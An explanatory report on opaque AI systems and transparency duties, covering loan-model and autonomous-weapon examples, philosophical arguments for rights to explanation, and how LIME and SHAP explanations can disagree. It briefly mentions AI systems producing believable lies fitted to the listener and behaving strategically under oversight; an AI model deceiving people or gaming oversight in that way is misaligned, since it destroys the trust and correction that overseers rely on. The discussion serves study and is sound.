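# Transparency duties for opaque AI systems and autonomous weapons, and their limits

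## What opacity is, and the different things transparency can mean

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists outputs ranging from trivial to grave: a restaurant tip, a declined credit card, a donor organ that goes to another patient, a refusal of bail and a target "identified and engaged". Many of the systems that produce such outputs are black boxes to the people around them, who know only what goes in and what comes out. Legislators, armed forces and campaigners have responded by demanding transparency, a general term for making information about a system available to someone. The information may be source code, a reason, a test result or a log, and the recipient may be a loan applicant, an auditor or a rival state.

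### A written rule and a learned model

Suppose a bank decides on small loans by a rule that one of its staff wrote down:

1. Refuse anyone under 18.
2. Refuse anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past two years.
3. Refuse if the monthly repayment would exceed 35% of monthly income.
4. Send the file to a loan officer if the applicant has held the present job for less than six months.
5. Approve everyone else.

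An applicant aged 34, with a steady job and a clean record, earns 2,400 a month and asks for a loan that would cost 900 a month. That is 37.5% of her income, so the bank refuses her under line 3, which sets the limit at 35%. She can check the sum, send a payslip if the bank has her income wrong, and work out that a loan costing 840 a month would pass. If she thinks the limit itself is foolish, she can question it, because somebody at the bank chose it and can defend it.

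Now the bank replaces the rule with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. It takes in the same five facts: age, missed payments, income, proposed repayment and months in the job. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A second layer does the same with the results of the first, and a final unit produces one number, the estimated chance of default. With 100 units in each of the two layers, the network has 10,801 adjustable values, including the constant that each unit adds to its total.

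A training program sets the weights in the bank's network. It starts from random values, runs past applicants through the network, compares the estimates with who repaid, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, repeating this many thousands of times. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses a similar loan-risk system to explain that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final weights. Training is attractive because it can find subtle patterns that no loan officer would have thought to write down.

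Suppose a neural network puts a loan applicant's chance of default at 0.31, and the bank refuses everyone above 0.25. No single rule in the network explains the score. A clerk could redo all the arithmetic, get 0.31 again and still not know the reason for it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes the general point that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, but its formula generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of what it models. The training procedure is not opaque in this way, and students often program it themselves in a first course, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. The opacity begins with the network that training produces.

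### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on how machines "think" separated three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) labels intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. All three can arise at the bank. If it keeps its five-line rule secret, it conceals a procedure the applicant could easily follow. If it publishes the rule as computer code, an applicant who cannot read code still cannot understand it. If it publishes the network, even a programmer faces the mismatch Burrell describes between optimisation over very many dimensions at once and the scale and style of human reasoning.

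Different sources of opacity call for different remedies. An order to disclose addresses concealment but does little about mismatch. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) judges that explanations can help with both illiteracy and mismatch, but that secrecy is hard to solve and in some cases people may not want to solve it. Most of this literature still starts from Burrell's division, though later papers have revised it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds forms that arise in governance, including the strategic behaviour of a system under oversight. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) sorts opacity into "shallow" (a matter of power), "standard" (a matter of processing method) and "deep" (a matter of what information the data hold, and how that stands up to new methods or more data).

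Scholars disagree about which source of opacity deserves the most attention. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that writers often overstate the technical kind. They say decision-makers justify deliberate opacity by citing trade secrecy or the fear that applicants will game the system, and that these justifications can also hide bias or inefficiency. Even when nobody can follow a model, its developer can usually disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan expects military AI to suffer from all three kinds and considers the mismatch the most serious. Part of the disagreement arises because the two positions concern different people. Cofone and Strandburg are thinking of a public that wants to supervise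 a decision-maker and can do much of that with data and error rates. Sullivan is thinking of a commander with full security clearance who still cannot tell why the software marked a building.

### Opaque to whom, and for how long

Opacity is always relative to somebody. Zednik uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements relevant to explaining it. A bank's secret rule is opaque to the applicant but not to the staff. Müller observes that a machine learning system is typically opaque to the expert as well as to the person affected.

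Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, ask instead whether anyone could understand the system. A system is opaque in practice when people could in principle understand it but lack the skill or time. It may have too many connections to go through, or developers may retrain it every few weeks, so that a review is out of date before it is finished. A system is opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. This can happen because science does not yet know the mathematics or natural laws at work, because the layers have no meaning that humans can fully identify, or because the system can rewrite its own program while running, so nobody can be sure afterwards which code ran. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

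The boundary between opacity in principle and opacity in practice is less firm than the terms suggest. Scientists may later learn what they do not yet know, and a log of every version would go a long way towards establishing which code was running. The remaining difficulty is layers without an identifiable meaning. Zednik expects better analytic techniques to make more of these systems explainable, but allows that some may stay opaque whatever anyone tries. Even opacity in practice is a serious problem for an applicant who needs a loan this month.

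### One word, several demands

Policy texts tend to combine different transparency demands, even though the recipients of the information and what they can do with it are quite different. Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, recounts that NATO's first AI strategy made "Explainability and Traceability" a single principle. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, of November 2023, calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Sullivan objects that this covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. In civil law, *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) groups traceability, interpretability and explainability under transparency. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of military AI, Marijan (2025) finds the term also used to cover predictability and reliability.

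| Term | Meaning | Who would receive the information | What that person could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Making information about a system available to someone, whatever the information and whoever the recipient | Anyone, from an applicant to a foreign government | Nothing definite, until a duty names the information and the recipient |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can follow how a model works from the model itself | A developer or technical examiner | Find a faulty step and correct it |
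| Explainability | The degree to which someone can give reasons for an output in a form its recipient can use | The person affected, or the official about to act on the output | Contest the decision, correct the data, or decline to act |
| Predictability | The degree to which people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects in given circumstances | Whoever decides where and when to use it | Keep it out of circumstances in which it fails |
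| Reliability | The degree to which a system performs as intended, consistently | A buyer, certifier or military procurement office | Accept it, reject it, or compare it with the alternative |
| Traceability | The ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, versions, settings and human choices led to an output | An accident investigator or a court | Locate the point of failure and the person who made the choice |
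| Auditability | The degree to which an examiner can check a system or its maker against stated criteria | An auditor or regulator | Report a breach, demand changes, withhold approval |

Authors disagree on how interpretability differs from explainability. Marijan ties interpretability to what a system's operators understand, and explainability to a technical understanding good enough to improve the model and hold people to account. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), interpretability concerns the mechanism that links inputs to outputs, and explainability concerns the causes and justification of particular decisions. By the paper's definition, the bank's five-line rule is interpretable and its network is not. The bank can still give the refused applicant a post-hoc explanation, such as "repayment high relative to income", which a separate method produces after the decision. This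 explanation may not accurately reflect how the network reached its decision.

Even inside the bank, people need different information. In Zednik's version of the loan case, the teller has to know what type of data to enter and which output to pass to the back office, while engineers need to find the internal variables that turn the input into the output. Marijan draws a similar distinction for militaries between internal transparency, where a military's own operators know how a system functions, and external transparency, where that information is shared with allies and beyond. She expects armed forces to be much more willing to offer internal transparency. A government can therefore promise "transparency" in good faith and mean only that it will train its soldiers.

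### Predictable, reliable, explainable

Two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. If both attempt the same ten tasks many times and average 80%, one might always succeed at eight tasks and always fail at the other two, while the other succeeds 80% of the time at every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes them. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A user of the first agent can do the two failed tasks by hand and leave the rest to the agent, but a user of the second has to check everything. Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only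 small gains in reliability.

Some writers count predictability as one part of reliability, but there is a case for keeping the two apart, because a system can be unreliable in a predictable way. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* imagines six self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5%. The performance of one depends on how winding the road is, so its owner can stay out of the mountains. In the least predictable system, any pattern is hard to find, if there is one.

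Predictability and explainability are also distinct, and a system's behaviour can have either one without the other. The same work mentions a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination, and extending that example shows both cases. Suppose that in thousands of trials the robot stalls on nine wet days out of ten, and its engineers have searched the network but cannot say why. The robot is predictable without being explainable, and the company keeps it indoors when it rains. Then on a dry morning it turns off the pavement into a car park. The engineers replay the recording and find that a shop had put in a mirrored window, in which the pavement seemed to continue to the left. When they mask the reflection, the robot goes straight. They now have a good explanation for a turn that nobody had foreseen, and it will help with the next mirrored window. The trials had supported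 predictions only about the conditions they covered.

### Weapons and targeting software

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This wording follows the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Under that draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of the target. The GGE is the body of states that discusses such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and decides by consensus.

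The group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before, the chair stated for the record that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for (automatic United Nations transcript). The chair also distinguished between a formation that the attacking personnel have identified themselves and a whole category of targets from which the system selects what to engage. Setting only the category does not exclude a weapon from the characterisation.

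Autonomy and opacity are separate properties, and a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Sari (2026) notes that radar-guided guns that detect and engage incoming threats have been in service since the early 1980s. More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted the best known of them, Phalanx. The hard cases are systems that are both autonomous and opaque.

A targeting-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. Press reports in 2023 described an Israeli system called the Gospel this way. Wood and Rebera compare the use of one opaque object detector in a targeting-support system and in an autonomous weapon. In the support system, the detector flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and no attack follows. In an autonomous weapon, the same error can lead to an attack,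 possibly too far away for anyone to call off. Users who do not know what triggers the error cannot plan around it.

The adviser is the safer arrangement only if the human checks its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn that review into a formality. States in the UN talks use the phrase "human judgement and control" for the human role required for lawful use of an autonomous weapon, while campaigners and the Red Cross use "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 argues that such control depends on users understanding the system well enough, since otherwise they lose the ability to predict what it will do. The example of the robot on wet days suggests that trials can make a system somewhat predictable without that understanding, though a battlefield is less likely than a pavement to resemble the trials.

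### From explanation to responsibility

A refused loan and a mistaken strike lead to much the same series of demands. The person affected, or the person about to act, wants an explanation. Explanations can be wrong or self-serving, so somebody needs a record of the data, the model version, the settings and the operator's actions to check them against. Few outsiders trust a record that stays with the maker, so they ask for an audit, a structured examination of the system or its maker against stated criteria. The audit is independent when the examiner does not answer to the maker. For weapons there is also legal review, a state's examination of whether it could use a new weapon lawfully, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the states that are party to it. Reviewers have to work from whatever test results and records exist by then. The final demand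 is for responsibility, which means that someone must answer in law for the harm. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that this demand can always be met. They speak of a responsibility gap, a supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

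## The arguments that opaque systems need transparency duties, and the replies

A demand for explanations, records or audits can be based on the rights of the public, the needs of the person affected, or the danger of relying on a system nobody understands. These arguments are separate, so refuting one may not refute the others.

### Power that people cannot check

In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", in which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites press reports of 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence against them and did not explain how it was using the tool.

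Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people have a complaint against power of this kind even when its holders use it well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials and companies use opaque computational systems to govern people, which means to settle, apply and enforce the norms of an institution.
2. Governing power is permissible only if its holders follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, unless some extremely valuable goal requires otherwise.
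3. Power meets those conditions only if the people under it can find out whether it does.
4. They cannot find out unless the powerful can explain how they decide.
5. So those who govern with opaque systems owe the governed explanations.

Companies govern in this sense when they police speech or decide what users see. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar uses the title phrase for automated systems that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar doubts that a company would settle much by replying that its users agreed to its terms, because one user's data allow inferences about others who never agreed, and because staying out of the digital world is too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative.

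The arguments depend mostly on the claim that power is legitimate only if people can find out whether it is. Lazar defends this claim with a story about a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. A constable then orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that he did not drop. She cannot prove her appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. His conclusion is persuasive, but a public list of names would have solved the problem without anyone explaining how the computer chose, so the story supports a duty to keep records better than it supports a duty to give reasons.

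Lazar wants the governed to be able to learn which rules a system applied, what data went into it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom to build and use it. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow the answers. The duty is to be able to explain on request. He does not think this requires detailed technical explanations of the model, and an account of the whole decision system is often enough.

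Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme shows how much such an account can reveal. It spread a benefit claimant's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging credits her with 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to owe money for the fortnights in which she had no income. Anyone who learns of the averaging can see the mistake. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, reports that campaigns publicising the method allowed people to correct wrong notices without knowing how the system had handled their own file. But Robodebt used a simple formula and was opaque only to people who did not know it. A government that uses a neural network may have no similarly simple method to publish.

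For such systems, Lazar also asks for evidence that the system responds to features that really matter for the decision. He compares a community that relies on models nobody understands to a person who decides everything by horoscope and, by luck, does well. Both are less self-determining than they could be. The comparison is imperfect, since tests may have shown that a model's success is not luck.

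Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, instead considers power legitimate when the people under it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. Research on procedural justice finds that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them. An unexplained decision therefore looks arbitrary even when it is accurate, so Abiri calls opacity a defect of legitimacy. Where nobody can explain each decision, he accepts "credible substitutes": stable published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

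But people can believe something is legitimate without good reasons. Abiri cites a study in China in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents. If belief were all that mattered, a soothing false explanation would work as well as a true one. Abiri warns against empty ceremony, but explaining what is wrong with it takes something like Lazar's requirement that people be able to judge correctly.

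Both versions also assume that people can use the information they get. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenged this assumption in 2016. According to the summary in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), they argue that the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing with knowing and treats systems as if they did not change. For example, an applicant who saw all the weights of the bank's neural network would know no more about why she was refused, and an examiner's findings might no longer hold after the bank retrains it.

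Ananny and Crawford also argue that transparency can achieve little where citizens cannot sanction officials. Pamuk argues that technical disclosure also gives new power to the experts who interpret it. Officials often do not understand the systems they buy, so they hire interpreters, frequently from the companies that built those systems. These experts decide what to simplify and what to leave out, and the public has no way to remove them.

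Disclosure works when it reaches people who can act on it. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Amazon's design kept workers from sharing information about the people who commissioned the tasks. Turkopticon exposed those who behaved badly, and workers used it to push collectively for better jobs. It gave them no information about how any software worked. Ananny and Crawford's critique is therefore a strong objection to only publishing a model, but a much weaker one to giving a regulator or a court information it has the power to use.

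### Answering back

The person on the receiving end has a complaint of her own. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating school teachers, as a guide to whom it should dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh compares their position with that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither defend himself nor know what he should have done differently. She argues for a right to explanation:

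1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak up for themselves in institutions that they cannot avoid and that shape their lives. This includes influencing the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected.
2. People who do not know the rules, or the reasons for them, can only guess at how to do these things.
3. Institutions can supply the rules and reasons at a tolerable cost.
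4. So people have a right to those explanations.

One could object that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who was rejected for a string of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position whose fathers were not lawyers would not have known they had anything to complain about, because a layperson who learns which feature counted against him still does not know why the employer thought it relevant.

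The case can also support the other side, since Behm's family complained without ever getting an explanation, and other people in his position most obviously lack a lawyer. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but they judge such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can give the explanations that people want for moral reasons, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Judging by outcomes would help if many people like Behm appear in the statistics. But an error rate does not reveal a single applicant whose file contains another person's missed payment, and she needs to know what the bank held against her.

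Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, an accurate one too complex to follow, and a personal one too expensive for the institution to write. She argues that institutions instead owe people a high-level description of their rules, plus free access to experts who can apply it to a person's case, as a welfare caseworker does. Even the experts will be unable to explain some systems. If such a system distributes serious harms or entitlements and gives people no opportunity to learn how to comply, the right to explanation forbids it. If it distributes benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough, and where little is at stake the right does not apply. Her position is stricter than Lazar's in one respect, since it can forbid a system outright on behalf of the individuals subject to it.

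Even a useful explanation may have a drawback for the person who gets it. Some explanations state what would have to change for the decision to be different, such as the size of a loan. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that gives parents this kind of advice on how to get their child back, which might be to keep appointments, give up alcohol or move house. The advice helps them reach their goal, but they have little choice except to obey it, they cannot question it, and the state gains power over their private lives. She would rather have governments publicly justify the system's aims and how it distributes benefits and burdens. In the visa case, a list of the phrases that the tool weighs most heavily would help a student edit her posts, but citizens who want to judge the policy need to know why the government counts those phrases as support for terrorism. Still, the parents need the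 advice too, because a public debate will not get their child back quickly.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that they sometimes violate this duty by using an automated system. This argument for transparency does not depend on whether the explanation helps anyone.

The bank's loan officers cannot fully explain their decisions either. In 2019 John Zerilli and co-authors asked whether critics hold algorithms to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. As Lazar presents the charge, nobody ever really knows why people decide as they do, and the reasons people give are often rationalisations after the fact. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly complain that defenders of the right to an explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable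 decisions in social and natural science policy.

Lazar answers that institutions do not need to know what goes on in a decision-maker's mind. A loan officer can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had, what rationale she recorded and whether she had the authority to decide. Those who run an algorithm can answer the same questions about it. Vredenburgh avoids the charge in another way, since her right applies to any institution of the relevant kind, including one staffed entirely by people. She adds that explanations of algorithms are easy to produce, so the requirements for them should be at least as strict as those for explanations of human decisions. But an easily produced post-hoc explanation may not be accurate, which weakens this last point.

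A machine's reach is also a reason to ask more of it than of a person. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States. Lazar notes that if the head of the company that owns it told the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, the change could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, whereas a prejudiced judge affects one courtroom. The double-standard charge therefore succeeds against anyone who insists on seeing the inner process that produced an output, since no human can supply that, but it does not justify withholding the rules, the evidence or the names of those responsible.

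### Trusting what nobody understands

The safety argument does not depend on anybody's right to reasons:

1. Tests show how a system behaves in the conditions that the tests covered.
2. In use, the system will meet other conditions.
3. People who do not understand why it works cannot tell in which new conditions it will go on working.
4. So nobody should trust an opaque system outside the conditions of its tests.

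The delivery robot that went into a car park because of a mirrored window is a small example. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that engineers who lack an accurate explanation of a failure will struggle to prevent the next one. He also argues that people who get used to accepting answers without reasons would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative.

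But the argument lets users choose between finding out how the system works and using it only in the conditions that the tests covered. The philosopher Alex John London defends the second option for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that in medicine the evidence that a treatment works is often firmer than the theory meant to explain it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, despite the suffering it caused, because they thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

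*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this position as a form of reliabilism that rests on an argument from consistency, which holds that doctors should judge machine learning by the standards of evidence they apply to other treatments. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it will miss illnesses that the more accurate model would have caught. London wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which studies have shown it to be accurate. He also wants trials comparing it with current practice before hospitals adopt it, and regular checks afterwards.

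A well-known case tests London's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network which predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than competing models rated asthmatics as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals typically sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the score to decide who could go home would have endangered asthmatics. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted something else, who is likely to die given the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a purpose nobody had validated.

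He is right about the mistake, but the case also shows what understanding a model can add. More testing on past patients would only have confirmed the score, since those asthmatics had received intensive care too. A trial of the new use would have exposed the problem, but at some risk to the patients in it, while a doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem beforehand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. If so, a hospital that cares only about accuracy may still have reason to want such explanations.

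Lazar's first answer to London is that accuracy does not give anyone the right to rule, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. This defends the legitimacy argument but not the safety argument. His second answer is that medicine is a favourable case for London's argument. Researchers can run trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can learn whether he would have been. Researchers can compare the predictions with what happened to defendants who were released, but judges released those defendants because they seemed safer. Armed forces are also worse placed than hospitals to test their systems, since they cannot run a trial in the next war. London's argument is strongest where errors are found quickly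 and the system is still used on the kinds of cases it was tested on.

### If no explanation is possible

Yampolskiy's main claim is much stronger than the safety argument requires. He calls a system unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation. He argues that advanced AI will be both. He is mainly concerned with a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted domains, and he grants that simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

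He illustrates the problem with a neural network that decides mortgage applications using 100 facts about the applicant. If the lender names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed. If it reports all 100 facts and all the network's weights, it has just handed over a copy of the network. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model without losing anything relevant, so it is a kind of lossless compression. No method can losslessly shorten everything. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one cannot be matched with a shorter string of its own.

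This counting argument proves that some strings resist compression, but not that any particular trained model does, and a model that has learned real patterns is not a random string. An explanation of one decision can also leave out whatever made no difference to it. For example, when the bank refused a loan under its written rule because of the repayment, its explanation could leave out the rule's line about time in the job.

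Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. He treats an explanation as a proof that a decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that checkmate follows in 12 moves. Since some true mathematical statements have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But the theorem concerns what a given formal system can prove, and nothing suggests that a loan decision or a diagnosis corresponds to an unprovable statement. Explaining why a network produced an output is also different from proving that the output was correct, and the network's arithmetic always provides a complete, if unhelpful, explanation. His argument about human limits is more plausible and doesn't depend on the theorem, since a system may rely on more factors at once than anyone can hold in mind.

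If Yampolskiy is right, nobody can give a complete and comprehensible account of every decision an advanced system makes, so nobody can have a duty to give one. A law that required such accounts would either forbid advanced systems or invite false accounts, and Yampolskiy expects that these systems could produce highly believable lies, fitted to the listener. At least three duties would survive. Whoever offers a simplified explanation should say that it is simplified. Developers can still keep records, run tests and state who authorised the system, none of which requires understanding it. And where people are entitled to an explanation that nobody can give, an institution can decline to use the system, as Vredenburgh's right would require in the gravest cases. Yampolskiy objects to a milder restriction, under which an AI would make only decisions that it can explain, because its decisions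 would then be worse and perhaps less safe. This is a real drawback, but its size depends on how much better the unexplainable decisions are, which again has to be tested.

### Which duty each argument supports

The legitimacy argument supports duties to the public to publish a system's rules and aims, record who authorised it and let independent auditors examine it. It also supports a duty to identify the people who must answer for the results, unless there is a responsibility gap. The contestation argument supports giving the person affected an explanation, a way to appeal and someone to help her use it. The safety argument supports testing, limits on use, monitoring and, for weapons, legal review. It supports explaining the model mainly to engineers and examiners, and only where the explanation would reveal a danger that tests miss. None of the arguments supports a general duty to publish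 a model's inner workings.

In war, the three arguments do not all apply to the same people. Lazar holds that armed forces owe explanations of their AI-assisted decisions to the elected representatives of the people they protect, in a secure setting, but owe none to the adversary. A foreign civilian under the flight path belongs to neither group. She cannot vote in the state that may strike her or appeal beforehand, so her protection depends mostly on the safety argument and on how carefully that state tests its weapons and limits their use.

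## How explanations of a model are made, and how far they can be trusted

Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant because its neural network scored her at 0.31, above the limit of 0.25. To explain the score, the bank could estimate how much each fact in her file contributed to it, search for a change that would have got her the loan, or replace the network with a model that its staff can understand. If it used a language model, it could also read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, or examine the activity inside the network. Each method suits a different question, and people often use one method to answer a question that calls for another.

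### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, such as income or age, a number for its contribution to one output. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the network and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the numbers that make up the explanation. If the scores rise by about 0.03 for every extra 100 in monthly repayment, the repayment gets a coefficient of that size. The formula describes the network only near this applicant, and how near depends on a setting the user chooses. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes.

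Even a rough description can expose a bad model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) mentions image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. LIME's inventors had deliberately trained a classifier with this flaw, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. A method called SHAP applies them to models, with the features as the team. The value for feature *i* is

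φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, and n is the number of features. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's own values and the others have values from a comparison group. The right-hand bracket is how much the output rises when feature *i* is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise from adding feature *i*, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

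For example, a bank's model might have only two features, income and debts. The average risk for past applicants is 0.20. It is 0.30 when only a new applicant's income is known, 0.40 when only her debts are known and 0.80 when both are known. Income adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes after debts, so it receives the average, 0.25. Debts add 0.20 when they come first and 0.50 when they come after income, so they receive 0.35. The two values add up to 0.60, the whole gap between 0.20 and 0.80. Because debts received the larger value, the bank tells her that they were the main reason.

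Now suppose an analyst compares her with the borrowers that the bank approved, whose average risk is only 0.05.

| Comparison group | Neither known | Income known | Debts known | Both known | Income receives | Debts receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Approved borrowers | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The main reason is now income, although the applicant, the model and the score of 0.80 are all the same. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why she looks riskier than applicants in general, and the other why she looks riskier than successful ones. An explanation that does not name its comparison group is therefore incomplete, and a bank that can choose the group after seeing the results can choose which reason to give. In both rows, income and debts together also add 0.30 more than the sum of what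 each adds alone, and the formula splits this extra amount equally between them by convention.

### Methods that disagree

A bank that applies several explanation methods to the same decision may get different reasons for it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal and another showed that it had weighed against it.

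The team then ran six methods on models trained on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, one with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants in the COMPAS records and the other with twenty for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. One of the team's measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If LIME lists repayment, income and age in that order, and SHAP lists income, repayment and age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is one third.

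For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

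Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods define contribution differently. LIME reports slopes near the applicant, while SHAP reports differences from a comparison group, so a feature can have a steep slope but a small difference. But the users did not know which definition they needed. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

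One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This spares users contradictory reports, but two methods can agree because they make the same mistake.

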